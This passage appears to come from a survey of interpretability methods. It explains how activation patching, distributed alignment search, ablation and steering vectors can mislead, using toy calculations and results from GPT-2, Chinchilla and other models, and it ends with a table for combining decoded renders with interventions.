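Several 2026 studies follow parts of this procedure. *Tool Calling* compares its steering directions with the output directions of the tools' names, which are fixed in advance. It averages over 198 pairs of tools per model, and even the weakest alignment it reports is 4.3 times the largest random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues used random samples of features and several random baselines, but they had a language model do the judging and took the examples in their paper from the best-scoring features. The 2021 BERT study was stricter in some respects, since it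 used human annotators who didn't know which sentences were random.

*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. A researcher who decodes components for that purpose can reasonably skip most of these steps, but should still report how many components they looked at.

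## When the causal test itself misleads

A render that stands out from random controls still needs a causal test, because the controls can't show whether the model uses the component. But the intervention used to test this can also mislead, by producing an effect the component never has in a normal run or missing one it does have.

### An effect from a component that does nothing

Suppose a component holds two numbers, x and y. The number x is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The output equals y, which is 0 in both cases. The component therefore encodes the concept but contributes nothing to the output.

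A researcher now patches from a run with the concept, in state (1, 0), into a run without it, in state (−1, 0). Copying the whole state gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. But suppose the researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The two states differ by (2, 0).
2. The strength of v in this difference is (2, 0)·v = √2.
3. Adding √2·v, which is (1, 1), to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

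The output rises from 0 to 1, as if the component had supplied the concept. The other possible patches give these results:

| Patch | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along x only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along y only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this case as an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The difference in x determines the size of the step, and because the direction is diagonal, part of that step changes y. The model never reaches the state (0, 1) by itself.

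A training procedure can easily find the diagonal, even though a researcher would be unlikely to pick it by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. In the toy case, patching along the diagonal has the largest effect, so DAS would tend towards it.

### Name order and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives some milk to someone whose name the model must predict. The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer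 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order inside that MLP block, and another in the residual stream just after it. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 numbers, which its output matrix compresses to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on anything later. They split the MLP direction into a part that the output matrix maps to zero and a part that affects its output. For the residual stream direction, they used the part that the name-copying heads read.

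Each patch's effect is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in logits. At 100%, the two names would be tied on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
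| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the toy case. It has a substantial effect, but most of that effect disappears when the part that has no influence on later layers is removed. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

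In a further control, the researchers gave an MLP block random weights, trained a direction in it, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This direction had an even larger effect than the original one. A random block can't have learned anything about name order, so the illusion seems to depend on the block's position in the network rather than on what it has learned.

They got similar results for facts. For each of 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, they trained a direction to change the model's answer, for example to make it continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along these directions usually changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the readable part or the whole MLP activation.

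These results are also relevant to ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with a similar change along one direction. When they removed the unread part of that direction, the new answer's probability rose by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. Editing a layer can therefore change a fact that the layer doesn't store, as other researchers had already observed.

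They suggest several checks on a direction that seems to work:

- Patch the whole component, and patch only the part of the direction that later layers read.
- Compare how much the read and unread parts vary between inputs. If only the unread part varies, the effect is suspect.
- Search in the residual stream where possible, since every update at a position has to pass through it.
- Find out which components write to the direction in normal runs. For the residual-stream direction, these were the same heads that earlier work had identified.

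### Whether it is an illusion at all

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several developers of DAS reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary with the input along directions that later weights don't use, so even a good direction can have a large unused component.

Their example is a small network, also from Makelov and colleagues, that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The output gets x from the third number, so both groups agree that (0, 0, 1) is a good direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this part alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20%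 of the full change, so the test would reject a good direction.

But the 20% depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula is for vectors of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full change from 1 to 5, because the effect of a patch grows with the square of the vector's length. Wu and colleagues incorrectly state that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The example still reveals a different weakness in the test. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because in a network with a single output the readable part of every direction lies along the same line. GPT-2's MLP blocks have 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

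Their criticism of the experiments is more persuasive. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that preference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it falls by about 50%.

That worry hardly applies to this experiment, because GPT-2 initially favored the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% still leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that models often spread a signal over several components, so one component can matter without being able to change the answer on its own.

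Wu and colleagues object that, in the factual-recall experiments, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of prompts. Such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work on any other fact. This seriously weakens the factual-recall results as evidence about properly used DAS. It doesn't affect the name-order results, because those test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

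The remaining disagreement is about what "encodes" means. For Wu and colleagues, a direction encodes a variable if changing it reliably makes the model behave as though the variable had changed, including on new examples. Under this definition, several different directions can encode the same variable at once. The diagonal in the toy case would also count if it worked reliably enough, even though replacing the component's whole state does nothing.

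Makelov and colleagues require the model to use the direction in its normal computation. They must therefore treat attention heads and MLP blocks as meaningful units, because rotating the coordinates of the small network can make the misleading direction look like the natural one. They also have to assume that the MLP block doesn't contain two real signals for name order that always cancel. They can't rule out such signals, but they consider them unlikely, partly because the random block gave the same result.

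The stricter definition is the right one for claims about what a component contributes to a normal run. Someone who only wants to control the output may not need it.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole state into a general check. They prove that if a researcher splits a state into parts at right angles to each other and patches each part separately, the separate effects sum to the whole state's effect, as long as the change is small enough for the network to be roughly linear. In the toy case, the two diagonals contribute 1 and −1, which sum to the whole state's 0. A part's effect can therefore exceed the whole state's only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

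Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each number. For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that any one direction can have is approximately

½ · (w·Δ + |w|·|Δ|)

w·Δ is the effect of the whole state. In the toy case, w = (0, 1) and Δ = (2, 0), so the formula gives ½ · (0 + 1 × 2) = 1, which equals the effect of the diagonal.

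Patching a trained direction often has a larger effect than replacing the entire input. On movie reviews, a direction trained with the usual DAS objective moved the answer of Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as far as replacing the input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. At most sites within the networks, patching the trained direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, including at some sites where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of maximising its own effect, removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a learned direction carries the concept.

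By this standard, even the good direction for name order is slightly inflated, since it reduced the preference by 140.7%, while the whole residual stream reduced it by only 123.6%. Most of that direction's effect is within what the network itself produces, but the MLP direction's entire 46.7% effect is excess.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as one of unnatural states. In its simplest example, natural states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.4r from its centre. Grant and colleagues found that averaged steering directions, SAE reconstructions and a version of DAS all move activations away from their natural distribution. This deviation is harmless if later layers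 ignore it, but it can also activate routes that the model doesn't normally use. Penalising unnatural states while training DAS reduced the deviation in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy.

One can also choose directions without looking at their effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) searches for subspaces that share as little information as possible. This criterion would rule out the split into two diagonals, because x determines the strength of both.

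### When the rest of the network compensates

The opposite error is an ablation that changes little although the component was doing its job. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, came across this when they compared two measures of importance in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they took:

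- the readout-based importance, which is the score that the layer's output gives to the model's top answer when decoded with the logit lens
- the ablation-based importance, which is the drop in that answer's final score when outputs from other prompts replace the layer's own.

For most layers and prompts, ablation gave the smaller of the two measurements. This is unexpected, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

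Ablating a layer can mislead because later layers change when an earlier one is missing. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP blocks often reduce the top answer's score, and they reduced it less after the ablation. These two changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in how the network's later contributions changed.

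Whether a render is correct depends on which kind of compensation occurs. Suppose a component adds 2 to the score for "cat", and removing it changes nothing. If a later layer normally subtracts 2, the word never reaches the output and the render is a false positive, like component A's in the toy model. If a backup adds 2 only when the component is missing, the component supplies "cat" in a normal run and the render is correct. Ablation alone can't distinguish these cases, so one has to decode the later layers in the normal run and check whether they contribute −2 or 0.

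In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's score minus the change expected from the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

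The amount of compensation varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. On average, though, the compensation was incomplete, so ablation can still identify the most important components, but it is less reliable for borderline ones.

Some of the self-repair is only a side effect of the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

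change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in the head's contribution

For example, if the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, rather than −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has responded to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalisation accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. They recommend holding S fixed during an ablation and advise against replacing outputs with zeros, because that changes the vector's length most.

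*Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, suggests ablating a suspected backup together with the component. This can reveal compensation that a single ablation hides, but only for backups that someone has thought to test.

### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

Similarly, a steering vector that works isn't necessarily the direction the model itself uses. The blog post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes a search that found more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each made a language model write code. The model is unlikely to have 800 separate representations of writing code.

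One possible explanation is that every vector contains a little of the same direction d. For vectors at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with d sum to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors share d equally, each can have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector with this cosine and a length of 28 pushes the model as far along d as d itself does at a length of 1. If the cosines reach this limit, the average of all 800 vectors points exactly along d, so steering with the average could test the explanation. Alternatively, later layers may turn many different changes into the same state, and there may be no single direction to find.

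Either explanation makes steering a weak check on a word list. If a vector has a cosine of only 0.035 with the direction that matters, its word list will mostly reflect the rest of the vector. The list could be nonsense even with a perfect decoder, which may partly explain why some function vectors steer well but decode badly. The list could also look meaningful by chance, and successful steering would then seem to confirm a wrong name.

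### Combining the render with the intervention

Rendering a component and intervening on it can give four results. In the table, "readable" means that the render shows the concept more clearly than random controls do, and "effect" means that the intervention changes the output as expected for that concept.

| Result | Explanations that remain | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, effect | The model uses the component for the concept. Or the intervention activates a route that is normally unused, or the direction merely promotes the word. | Patch the whole component, and then only the part that later layers read. Test a task where the concept is a step towards a different answer, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant". |
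| Readable, no effect | A backup compensates for the loss, or later layers erase the component's output. The model may also hold the concept without needing it for this task, or the decoder may have added it. | Decode the later layers before and after the ablation, and ablate suspected backups too. Repeat the intervention on a task that requires the concept. To test the decoder, use one trained separately. |
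| Not readable, effect | The decoder can't express what the component does. Or the vector overlaps slightly with the direction that matters, or the intervention creates an unnatural state. | Use a decoder that includes the later layers. Remove the overlap with known directions and steer again. Repeat the patch with values from normal runs. |
| Not readable, no effect | The component has nothing to do with the concept. Or the decoder misses the concept and a backup hides the effect, or the component hardly differed between the two runs. | Check that the component varies with the concept on natural inputs. If it does, ablate it together with possible backups and try another decoder. |
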